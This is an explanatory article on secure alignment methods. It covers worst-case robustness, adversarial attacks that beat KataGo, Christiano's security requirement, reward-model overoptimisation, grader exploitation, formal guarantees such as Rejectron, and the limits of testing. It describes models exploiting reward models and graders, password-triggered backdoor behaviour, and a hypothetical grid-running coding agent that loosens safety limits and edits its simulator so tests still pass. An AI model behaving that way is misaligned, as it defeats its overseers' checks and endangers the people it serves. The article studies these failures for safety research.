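# Secure alignment algorithms: designing for adversarial inputs instead of average behaviour

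## What it means for an alignment method to be secure

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that tries to do what the people responsible for it want. An alignment method, or alignment algorithm, is a procedure for training or supervising an AI to do this. In one widely used method, developers have people compare pairs of a model's answers, train a second program to predict which answer those people will prefer, and then adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. The method relies on the judgement of the people comparing answers, called overseers, who may use AI to help them.

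An alignment method is secure if the AI it produces never turns against its users, even when an adversary chooses the AI's inputs. An adversary here is any person, program or search process that selects inputs to make the system fail. This requirement, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in a February 2017 essay, is much stricter than good behaviour in ordinary use.

### Average case and worst case

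Developers mostly judge machine-learning systems by average-case performance, which is the average result over inputs drawn from some distribution, usually one that resembles the training data. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the allowed input it handles worst. If p(x) is the probability of an input x, and L(x) is the loss, meaning how bad the system's behaviour on x is, then the average-case loss is the sum of p(x) · L(x) over all inputs, and the worst-case loss is the largest L(x). Making an input rarer therefore reduces its effect on the average-case loss but not on the worst-case loss.

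A model could behave disastrously on one input in a trillion and perfectly on the rest. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the fault, and training that improves average behaviour would do almost nothing to correct it. But an adversary who knows the input could cause the disaster at will.

If the gap closes as systems become more capable, it should do so in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its training should already have corrected any weakness that is easy to find.

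KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that plays out promising continuations. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and more visits make the program stronger. The team estimates that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. A match in July 2026 gives some idea of its strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

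Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of the program and learned only from its own side of the board. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. While a self-play program predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent chose them the same way it does, the attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It began training with random weights against early, weak versions of KataGo and progressed to stronger ones.

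The first successful opponent used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules for computer play. After the team added a rule to KataGo that forbade premature passing, this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second run of the attack produced a new opponent that lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. In most of the games KataGo lost, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

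The ring-building opponent loses to human amateurs, so its wins did not come from playing Go well. Its trick is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server without computer help, according to *Human games*, the team's archive of the matches.

### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 search visits per move. After further training against the defended program, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different ring.

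Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and added two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network's patch-by-patch processing of the board might cause the blind spot. In every case, the researchers then trained a new attacker against the finished defence.

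| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

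The two rows for the arms race describe different attackers. One won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and the other won 42% using 26%. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player would find the differences trivial. One attacker used a new kind of attack, winning 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

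The defences helped, but none withstood an attacker that could adapt to it. *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% once the defender searched 4,096 visits, and another's fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources.

Wu's most recent comments are in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. After training on more hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu calls the underlying issue "still unsolved". Capturing races in Go combine so many factors that the examples will always miss some configuration, whereas a person often grasps the idea after seeing a few examples.

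Go is only one game, and KataGo's original designers were not aiming for robustness, but the results refute the general claim that very strong average play ensures good worst-case play. They also show that a clean record can be weak evidence of security. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

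### The requirement of February 2017

Christiano's essay begins with the observation that much ordinary software works well enough, which people learn by trying it. Trying it is no longer a reliable test once an adversary is involved. Christiano therefore proposed that researchers look for alignment methods that work in the "least convenient world", where nature itself behaves like an adversary. Wherever the designer is unsure how training will turn out or what the system will encounter, the designer has to assume the worst case. Showing that a method passes this test takes argument and analysis. Experiments can contribute, but they are not enough on their own because they sample only some inputs and some possible worlds.

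Christiano gave three reasons for so strict a standard, and critics dispute how far they justify it.

The future is hard to foresee, and a researcher who predicts that a method will probably work is likely to be too optimistic. This mistake is harder to make when the researcher has to argue for why the method works. Requiring such an argument is useful in research done long before anyone needs the results, and would be even if no attacker ever appeared.

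Progress may also become too fast for trial and error. People are used to technology that changes slowly compared with human judgement and planning, which leaves time to release a product, watch it fail and fix it. Christiano thought it quite likely that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration, when that cycle might be too slow.

The world also contains real adversaries. Insecure software does limited harm while machines control modest sums under close human supervision, but it is far more dangerous when machines have primary responsibility for enforcing the law. Christiano worried more about a future in which launching an attack requires only money, and successful attacks fund further ones, than about human hackers. If almost all software relies partly on machine learning, and machine learning is insecure, it becomes hard to write any secure software.

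### Why the requirement is narrower than good performance

No system does well on every input. A diagnostic program given forged test results will return a wrong diagnosis, however its developers trained it. Christiano conceded this, but defended the more limited hope that no input will make an AI work against the people it serves.

That hope applies only as long as people keep physical control of the computing hardware and the training process. An intruder who can rewrite a model's weights can turn it into a different, hostile model, and no property of the original training method could prevent that. The formal versions of the requirement have to specify exactly which powers the adversary has.

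In another essay, from February 2018, Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure. A benign failure comes from incompetence, while in a malign failure the system uses its abilities against its overseers. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills fails benignly if a garbled invoice leads it to pay the wrong amount, but malignly if a peculiar invoice leads it to divert money to an outside account and falsify the records. KataGo's lost rings are benign failures, even though the defeats are total.

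A secure alignment method, in Christiano's sense, rules out an intelligent system working to make the damage from a failure worse and to keep people from repairing it. It does not rule out benign failures, however severe, and a benign failure in a system that runs a power grid can kill people.

Christiano had a technical reason for thinking the narrower target of avoiding malign failures more attainable. Hurting people deliberately takes competence, and a model gets its competence from training, which adjusts its weights step by step to improve its results on the training data. A part of the model that never does anything during training cannot become intelligent. A malign failure should therefore depend on parts that were active in training, when the model behaved well, and an inspector could in principle look for it there. Inspectors can't narrow the search for blunders in the same way,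 because a system can be incompetent in any number of ways. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

The distinction between the two kinds can also be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. For each strategy s, the predicted value is the true value plus some error e(s). A search for the highest predicted value favours good strategies, but it equally favours strategies with a large positive e(s). The more strategies the system can consider, the more likely it is to find one that looks excellent only because the prediction is wrong about it. A slightly wrong guess about human preferences, which is only a failure of competence, can therefore lead a capable optimiser to put all its intelligence into something that people do not want.

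Christiano responded by changing what the system aims at. A *corrigible* system tries to keep its overseers informed and able to correct it, instead of pursuing its best guess at what they would ultimately like. He was optimistic that this would make the distinction between malign and benign failures clearer, though he called the hope highly speculative.

Security alone would be easy to achieve, since a developer could build something harmless, such as a spreadsheet, instead of an AI. Christiano therefore added two requirements. A method is competitive if the AI it produces is about as capable and as cheap as the best AI that anyone could build by other means. It is scalable if it works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

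### Security problems and alignment problems

The requirement grew out of Christiano's earlier claim that security and alignment are nearly the same set of problems. The essay *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* sets out the reasoning. An AI that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. And if an AI could fail severely, an attacker with something to gain will probably trigger the failure before it happens by accident. Christiano credited much of this view to Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI, who expected that solving the security problems would also solve the alignment problems.

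The overlap is not perfect. An early reply to Christiano described an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders who do not know the password cannot trigger the failure, so no attack would give early warning of it. Others doubted that working out in detail what people value has any close counterpart in computer security. Christiano agreed that the analogy with today's security problems is loose there, but expected that a harmful gap between an AI's values and human values would most likely appear in a situation somebody had designed to expose it.

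The two fields most clearly share what practitioners call the security mindset, the habit of assuming that someone clever is looking for the flaw and treating an exotic failure as a serious defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, uses passwords to show how deep this mindset can go. An ordinary designer puts a password on the system. A more careful one also encrypts the password file, although nobody is supposed to have access to it. A designer with the deep version of the mindset stores only scrambled values, computed from each password and some random data, instead of the passwords themselves, so that even an attacker who steals and decrypts the file learns little.

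In alignment, the adversary may be the system being built. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares such a system to a bridge that, if its engineers get it slightly wrong, looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down all at once. The essay contrasts this with a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way to add new terms to an AI's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Fixing flaws as they appear is reasonable if nothing more capable than the designers is searching for the next flaw of the same kind. With Go-playing AIs, attackers were trained to find such flaws, and each repair lasted only until the next attacker had finished training.

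One reply to the essay questions whether designers need to accept such a contest. They could try to prevent a powerful hostile optimiser from arising, for example by detecting the early signs and stopping. Their detector would need a very low failure rate, but it would not have to withstand an intelligent opponent.

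## Stating the adversary and the failure to be ruled out

Calling an alignment method secure means little until the designer specifies the adversary and the failure to be ruled out. A threat model describes what the adversary knows, what it can change and how much it can compute. The designer also has to define the behaviour the method must never produce, clearly enough that someone could look at a case and decide whether it is a failure.

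### Who may choose the inputs

The most familiar adversary is a person with something to gain, such as a spammer who alters explicit images until a platform's filter stops recognising them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points to evidence that some real spammers do this crudely, by pasting a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Much research on image classifiers assumes that attackers change pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and a threat model with that limit would exclude these spammers.

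The inputs can also be chosen by another AI, which may be the one the developer is trying to align. Most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main system, such as a reward model that scores its answers. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that these proposals fail if the main system exploits its helpers. The likelihood of this depends partly on the main system's ability and incentive to do so. A system with the helper's weights and a large computing cluster can do far more than one with only rough information about the kind of test to expect. Training against a reward model favours any answer that the reward model overrates, so FAR.AI rated the risk there as high, though it called its ratings subjective. It rated the risk from imitating human demonstrations as low to medium, because fooling a helper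 doesn't help a model match the data. There is some pressure to fool even a tool that only audits models if developers use its verdicts to decide which training runs to abandon.

An adversary in this sense can be a process without intent, such as gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's weights during training. Gradient descent moves towards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that scores well only because of errors in the scoring. A trained model can also be the adversary if it has learned to behave well until a particular cue appears.

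Finally, there may be no adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to spot abnormal lung scans from images made before 2019. It may miss the signs of COVID-19, which those images could not have shown. Designers who assume Christiano's "least convenient world" treat such surprises as if an enemy had arranged them. This is stricter than natural changes require, since a virus does not adapt to a classifier's weights or defences, but it means designers do not have to predict how the world will change.

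### A grader, a search and one error in a million

Suppose an AI generates plans, a grader scores them, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest score. The grader wrongly approves one plan in a million, and scores it so highly that the AI picks such a plan whenever it generates one. If the plans are drawn independently, the chance that n of them include at least one wrongly approved plan is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

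| Plans tried | Chance of carrying out a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. To keep the risk at 0.01% while the AI tries ten million plans, the designer would need a grader that errs about once in a hundred billion plans. Picking the best of n random draws makes any given outcome at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, so a grader's error rate has to fall by the same factor as the search grows.

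The example assumes that every wrongly approved plan gets a top score, which is pessimistic. If the grader's mistakes were mostly mediocre plans that it rated as decent, a search for the best plan would usually pass over them. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the search draws plans at random. A search that learns from earlier scores can head towards the grader's mistakes, as the Go attackers did.

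### How far developers can push a learned grader

Reward models are graders of this kind, and researchers have measured what happens when developers optimise against them. This requires knowing the true quality of the answers, but human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They called its scores "gold", used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

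One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy's score. In both cases Gao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it began, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

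- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α term is the benefit of optimisation and the β term is the damage. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

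The same pattern appears when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to such methods. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites theoretical work in which a rise and then a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that resemble best-of-n.

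More preference data should allow more optimisation, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. In their model, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they carry no information about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and the largest of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

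Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. This fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, though for the smallest proxies it was hard to tell apart from plain log M. If the law holds, more data raises the peak gain only slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double it.

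A more accurate grader does not necessarily train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models that judged pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when each judge supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings. Within a single training run, too, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

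The writers also lost more quality after their peak with reasoning judges than with verdict-only judges, an average of 130 Elo points (the scale used to rank chess players) compared with 60. In one setting, a writer rose to 803 points and ended at 501, while a writer with an untrained judge of the same size was at 542 by the same step.

The gold model in this study is fallible. It learned from Reddit votes and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It is also a verdict-only judge, so it may favour writers trained with verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best stories from the two groups, it preferred the verdict-only group's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which group was better. In one of the settings where verdict-only judges did well, 94% of the winning writer's stories opened with the same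 line. Despite these doubts, the study still shows that accuracy on a fixed test does not reveal how well a judge will hold up once a writer is training against it.

All these curves describe average quality. They can show that optimisation has gone too far, but a developer who stops exactly at the peak may still have a model that does something terrible on rare prompts. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may no longer hold once models can.

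Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when optimising a flawed objective leads to disaster and not just to mediocre results. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that random behaviour would clear. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid and must minimise outages while passing regular simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, neither of which an incompetent agent could have done.

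Their main theorem is that the objective must contain at least D/a bits of information about people's true preferences for a fully capable agent to stay above the safety threshold. Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures the gap between the threshold and the value an agent would produce by optimising an arbitrary objective.

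How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for arbitrary objectives and a third parameter of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photo file. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent by assuming that identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the next. A critic could accept the theorem and dispute both assumptions. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, some objective with very little information still improves on random behaviour if the agent optimises it only gently.

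### Turner's proposal: do not build the search

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should avoid this contest altogether. Turner objected to agents whose only goal is to find plans that a grader will rate highly, because that design makes them look for the grader's mistakes. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an agent as intelligent as the grader.

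Turner illustrated the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever the mother would *evaluate* as hard work, and the other cares about working hard. They behave alike while they are young. As the first child grows cleverer, it finds more ways to earn a good evaluation without working, such as spending time near the gym teacher on whom the mother has a crush. The second child has no reason to use such tricks. In Turner's account, the second child's values guide its search for plans, and it does not search for plans that would confuse those values. It also has reason to avoid lines of thought that might lead it to fool itself, since it would then work less hard. Its values therefore only have to work well in the situations it actually meets, not on every imaginable plan.

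Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, because somebody still has to instil the value. If a trainer who wants an agent to value diamonds accidentally rewards it for producing pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its intelligence. Shah also pointed out that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent it grades cannot exploit its errors. Turner replied that an agent with slightly wrong values may stumble on a bad plan, whereas an agent that seeks high evaluations searches for one.

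Under Turner's distinction, an agent that considers a few sensible plans stays near the top row of the table above, while one that searches for the highest score moves towards the bottom. But the proposal concerns what the finished agent wants. Turner accepted that developers might use a grader during training to instil the right values, and the over-optimisation in these experiments happens during training. The proposal also does not stop outsiders from giving the agent misleading inputs, even if the agent never looks for them itself.

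### How capable an adversary?

No system can withstand an unlimited adversary, who could break into the building. Before the February 2017 essay, Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, argued over where to set the limit. Dai hoped that alignment would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano answered that it would be enough to withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Ordinary security flaws are troubling because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

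Dai agreed that this adversary was more realistic but could not see how it made the problem easier. Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, which would require a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI that available computing power allows" and a way to use it. Nobody has such a definition. The other is to find the flaws before the attackers do, which fails if the attackers are even slightly smarter than the defenders.

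Christiano thought the most promising approach was a version of the second, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that cause catastrophes and the developer trains the AI on them. Dai doubted that any red team could stand in for every AI that the same computing power could produce, since a different AI might find a different class of flaw. The red team would also have to learn from a human judge what counts as a catastrophe, and the judge would be bound to miss some. Christiano agreed that there was no solution yet, but hoped to start from an AI that is safe on most inputs and repeatedly make its bad inputs harder to find. Christiano also conceded that the method proposed for this did not use the assumption that the attacker is not too powerful.

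Dai's doubt stands on that narrow point. Cryptographers benefit from assuming limits on computing power because they can often show that anyone who breaks a code could also solve a particular mathematical problem that nobody has yet solved. The limit "no smarter than the best AI" isn't tied to any such problem. It still makes the goal coherent, because the designer doesn't have to defend against attacks that nobody could carry out.

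### Ways to write the requirement

Let the loss L(x) run from 0 for harmless behaviour to 1 for the failure the designer wants to rule out. If the aim is to exclude only malign failures, a benign mistake counts as 0. The table shows how each of five requirements applies to a model that fails on one input in a trillion.

| Requirement | Formal statement | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The average of L(x) over a distribution D is at most ε | Passes unless ε is below one in a trillion |
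| Quantile | For x drawn from D, L(x) exceeds a threshold with probability at most q | Passes unless q is below one in a trillion |
| Maximum loss | L(x) is at most ε for every allowed x | Fails |
| Low regret | Over T rounds, total loss exceeds that of the best policy in a comparison class by at most R(T) | Passes if the input turns up once and R(T) is at least 1 |
| Safety on inputs that are easy to sample | Every procedure that generates inputs at a cost of at most B produces a bad one with probability at most ε | Depends on how hard the input is to find |

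Expected loss can account for severity, because a designer could give a disaster a loss of a billion instead of 1, whereas a quantile limits only how often bad outcomes occur, regardless of how bad they are. But both depend on the distribution D, and an adversary's power is the ability to replace D.

Maximum loss can be defined without a distribution over inputs, but it treats a flaw that nobody could find in the lifetime of the universe the same as one that anybody could find in an afternoon. FAR.AI deliberately chose a weaker standard and counted robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Under this definition, robustness can count as solved even if an attacker can permanently trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. An attacker may also divert most of the AI's resources for a while, as long as the harm is not permanent and the attacker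 eventually runs out of ways to exploit the AI.

Low regret is a similar guarantee from online learning, where an adversary may choose every input in a sequence and the learner adjusts after each one. If the regret R(T) over T rounds grows more slowly than T, the learner's average excess loss relative to the best policy in a comparison class falls towards zero. That suits a system that can recover from its mistakes, such as one that sets prices, but not one whose first mistake could be irreversible. A system can also have low regret while doing badly on inputs where every policy in the comparison class does badly. Even allowing the learner to abstain does not always make online learning possible. Goldwasser and colleagues note that when arbitrary examples arrive one at a time, a learner cannot learn even a class as simple as intervals on a line.

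Christiano preferred a requirement of the last kind, that the AI should behave acceptably with high probability on any distribution of inputs that is sufficiently easy to sample from. The idea is to measure how hard it is to find a bad input instead of what share of inputs are bad.

Two imaginary models show why the share of inputs that cause misbehaviour is not enough. The first misbehaves only when its input contains a 256-bit password that appears in plain text in its code. The second misbehaves only when its input contains two different messages with the same 256-bit hash, a short fingerprint computed by a strong hash function. A random guess triggers either model with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. But anyone who reads the first model's code can trigger it at once, while reading the second model's code hardly helps, because cryptographers design hash functions to make finding such a pair infeasible.

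If a fraction p of inputs from some source are bad, an attacker who can sample from that source needs about 1/p tries to hit one, so common bad inputs are always easy to find. Rare ones may be easy or hard to find. The ring positions that defeated KataGo were rare in ordinary play, but a program trained to beat it still found them. Difficulty also depends on the attacker, so anyone claiming security has to state what the attacker can see and how large B is, and the claim may stop holding as computing gets cheaper.

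If even one bad input exists, a one-line program can print it using very little compute, so a requirement that covers *every* low-compute procedure for generating inputs becomes a requirement on maximum loss again. Cryptographers avoid the same problem by fixing the attacker's procedure before making the random choices that go into the system, so the attacker has to find the flaw and can't write it into the procedure in advance. For a trained model, those random choices would include the initial weights and the order of the training data, and B would have to cover all the work of finding the bad input.

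### A guarantee for a classifier that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee against an adversary with unlimited computing power. They did this by letting the classifier decline to answer and giving it the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which ones to decline.

Both allowances are necessary. A classifier that must always answer will be wrong somewhere, and an adversary who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly. A classifier whose abstention rule is fixed in advance has the same weakness. A classifier that receives the whole batch before answering can detect when suspiciously many inputs fall in the same region.

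In the formal setting, an unknown rule f gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1, and f belongs to a known class of rules C. The richness of C is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible way. The learner receives n labelled training examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test examples from a distribution Q, which may be completely different. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. A learner (ε, δ, n)-PQ-learns C if, for every P, every Q and every f in C, with probability at least 1 − δ,

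Pr(x is outside S, for x from P) + Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x) and x is in S, for x from Q) ≤ ε.

An algorithm is called a PQ-learner without qualification only if it also runs in polynomial time and needs a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The definition limits wrong answers on the new distribution Q but abstentions on the old distribution P. It does not limit abstentions on Q because Q may consist entirely of inputs that no learner could be expected to label correctly, and the learner should then abstain on all of them. Limiting abstentions on P stops the learner from meeting the requirement by never answering. When Q resembles P, this limit also restricts abstentions on Q, because the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, a measure of their difference that runs from 0 to 1.

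A second version of the guarantee allows a stronger adversary. The learner first trains h. The adversary then sees h, f, the training data and a fresh batch of n examples from P, and may replace any number of the examples in that batch with anything. The learner chooses S only after that.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h from C that makes as few errors as possible on the training data. Since f is in C, h makes none.
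2. Look for another classifier c in C that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, abstain from now on wherever c and h differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Ordinary training can find the classifier c needed in step 2. The learner makes an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled the opposite of how h labels it. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on this set is c.

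The proof that Rejectron makes few errors relies on the true rule, f, being one of the candidates in step 2, though the algorithm doesn't have to identify which one. f agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs the algorithm had not rejected, f would disagree with h on every one of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron also abstains on few normal inputs. Every c it uses agrees with h on the training data, so it never abstains on a training example. Its rule for abstaining combines only a limited number of classifiers from a class of limited richness, so the rule is unlikely to accept every training example but reject many fresh examples from the same source, P.

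With probability at least 1 − δ, both the error rate on the adversary's batch and the abstention rate on the original batch are therefore at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 5.9%. With a million examples, it falls to about 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general, because for some classes errors and abstentions together must be at least a constant times √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same source, the error can fall roughly as d/n.

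The guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold in alignment. The correct labels must not change between training and testing, and the true rule must belong to C. If the best rule in C still makes errors at a rate η, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so a 1% error rate for the best rule can mean a combined rate of roughly 10%. Abstaining must also be safe. An online platform can hold an image for a moderator, but a system steering a vehicle has to act.

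Even where every condition holds, the theorem limits the number of errors an adversary can cause, not their severity. In the example with 100,000 inputs, it allows about 5,900 wrong answers on a batch the adversary chooses. That may be an excellent result for a spam filter, but if one malign failure is too many, the designer would need ε* below 1/n, which the lower bound rules out for the classes it covers.

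## What testing can and cannot show

A developer who cannot meet the conditions of such a theorem can still run the system on many inputs and count its failures. Finding none is some evidence that the system is secure. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests, and even more on how the developer chose them.

### How much a clean record rules out

If a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will face in use, its chance of passing n tests drawn at random from the same distribution is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so when a system passes all n tests, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on its failure rate.

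A million clean tests are therefore consistent with up to three failures per million uses. A service with a billion uses a day could then fail up to 3,000 times a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of use.

The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero. A developer may have good reasons to think so, such as an understanding of how training shaped the system. But this stronger claim is then based on those reasons, and the tests add little support.

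The same arithmetic applies to commercial aviation, which aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie (2026) compares this standard with the needs of alignment in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Test flights alone could support that figure only after three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, because alignment researchers lack aviation's accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions.

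The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If that distribution changes but no input becomes more than k times as likely, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold, and the bound becomes 3k/n. If users start to send inputs that could not have appeared in testing, the old tests give no bound.

A model's rate of misbehaviour often changes after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions, but a test before release would have missed those changes too.

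Language models choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer to a query does not show that the next will be harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first took a single answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

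| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

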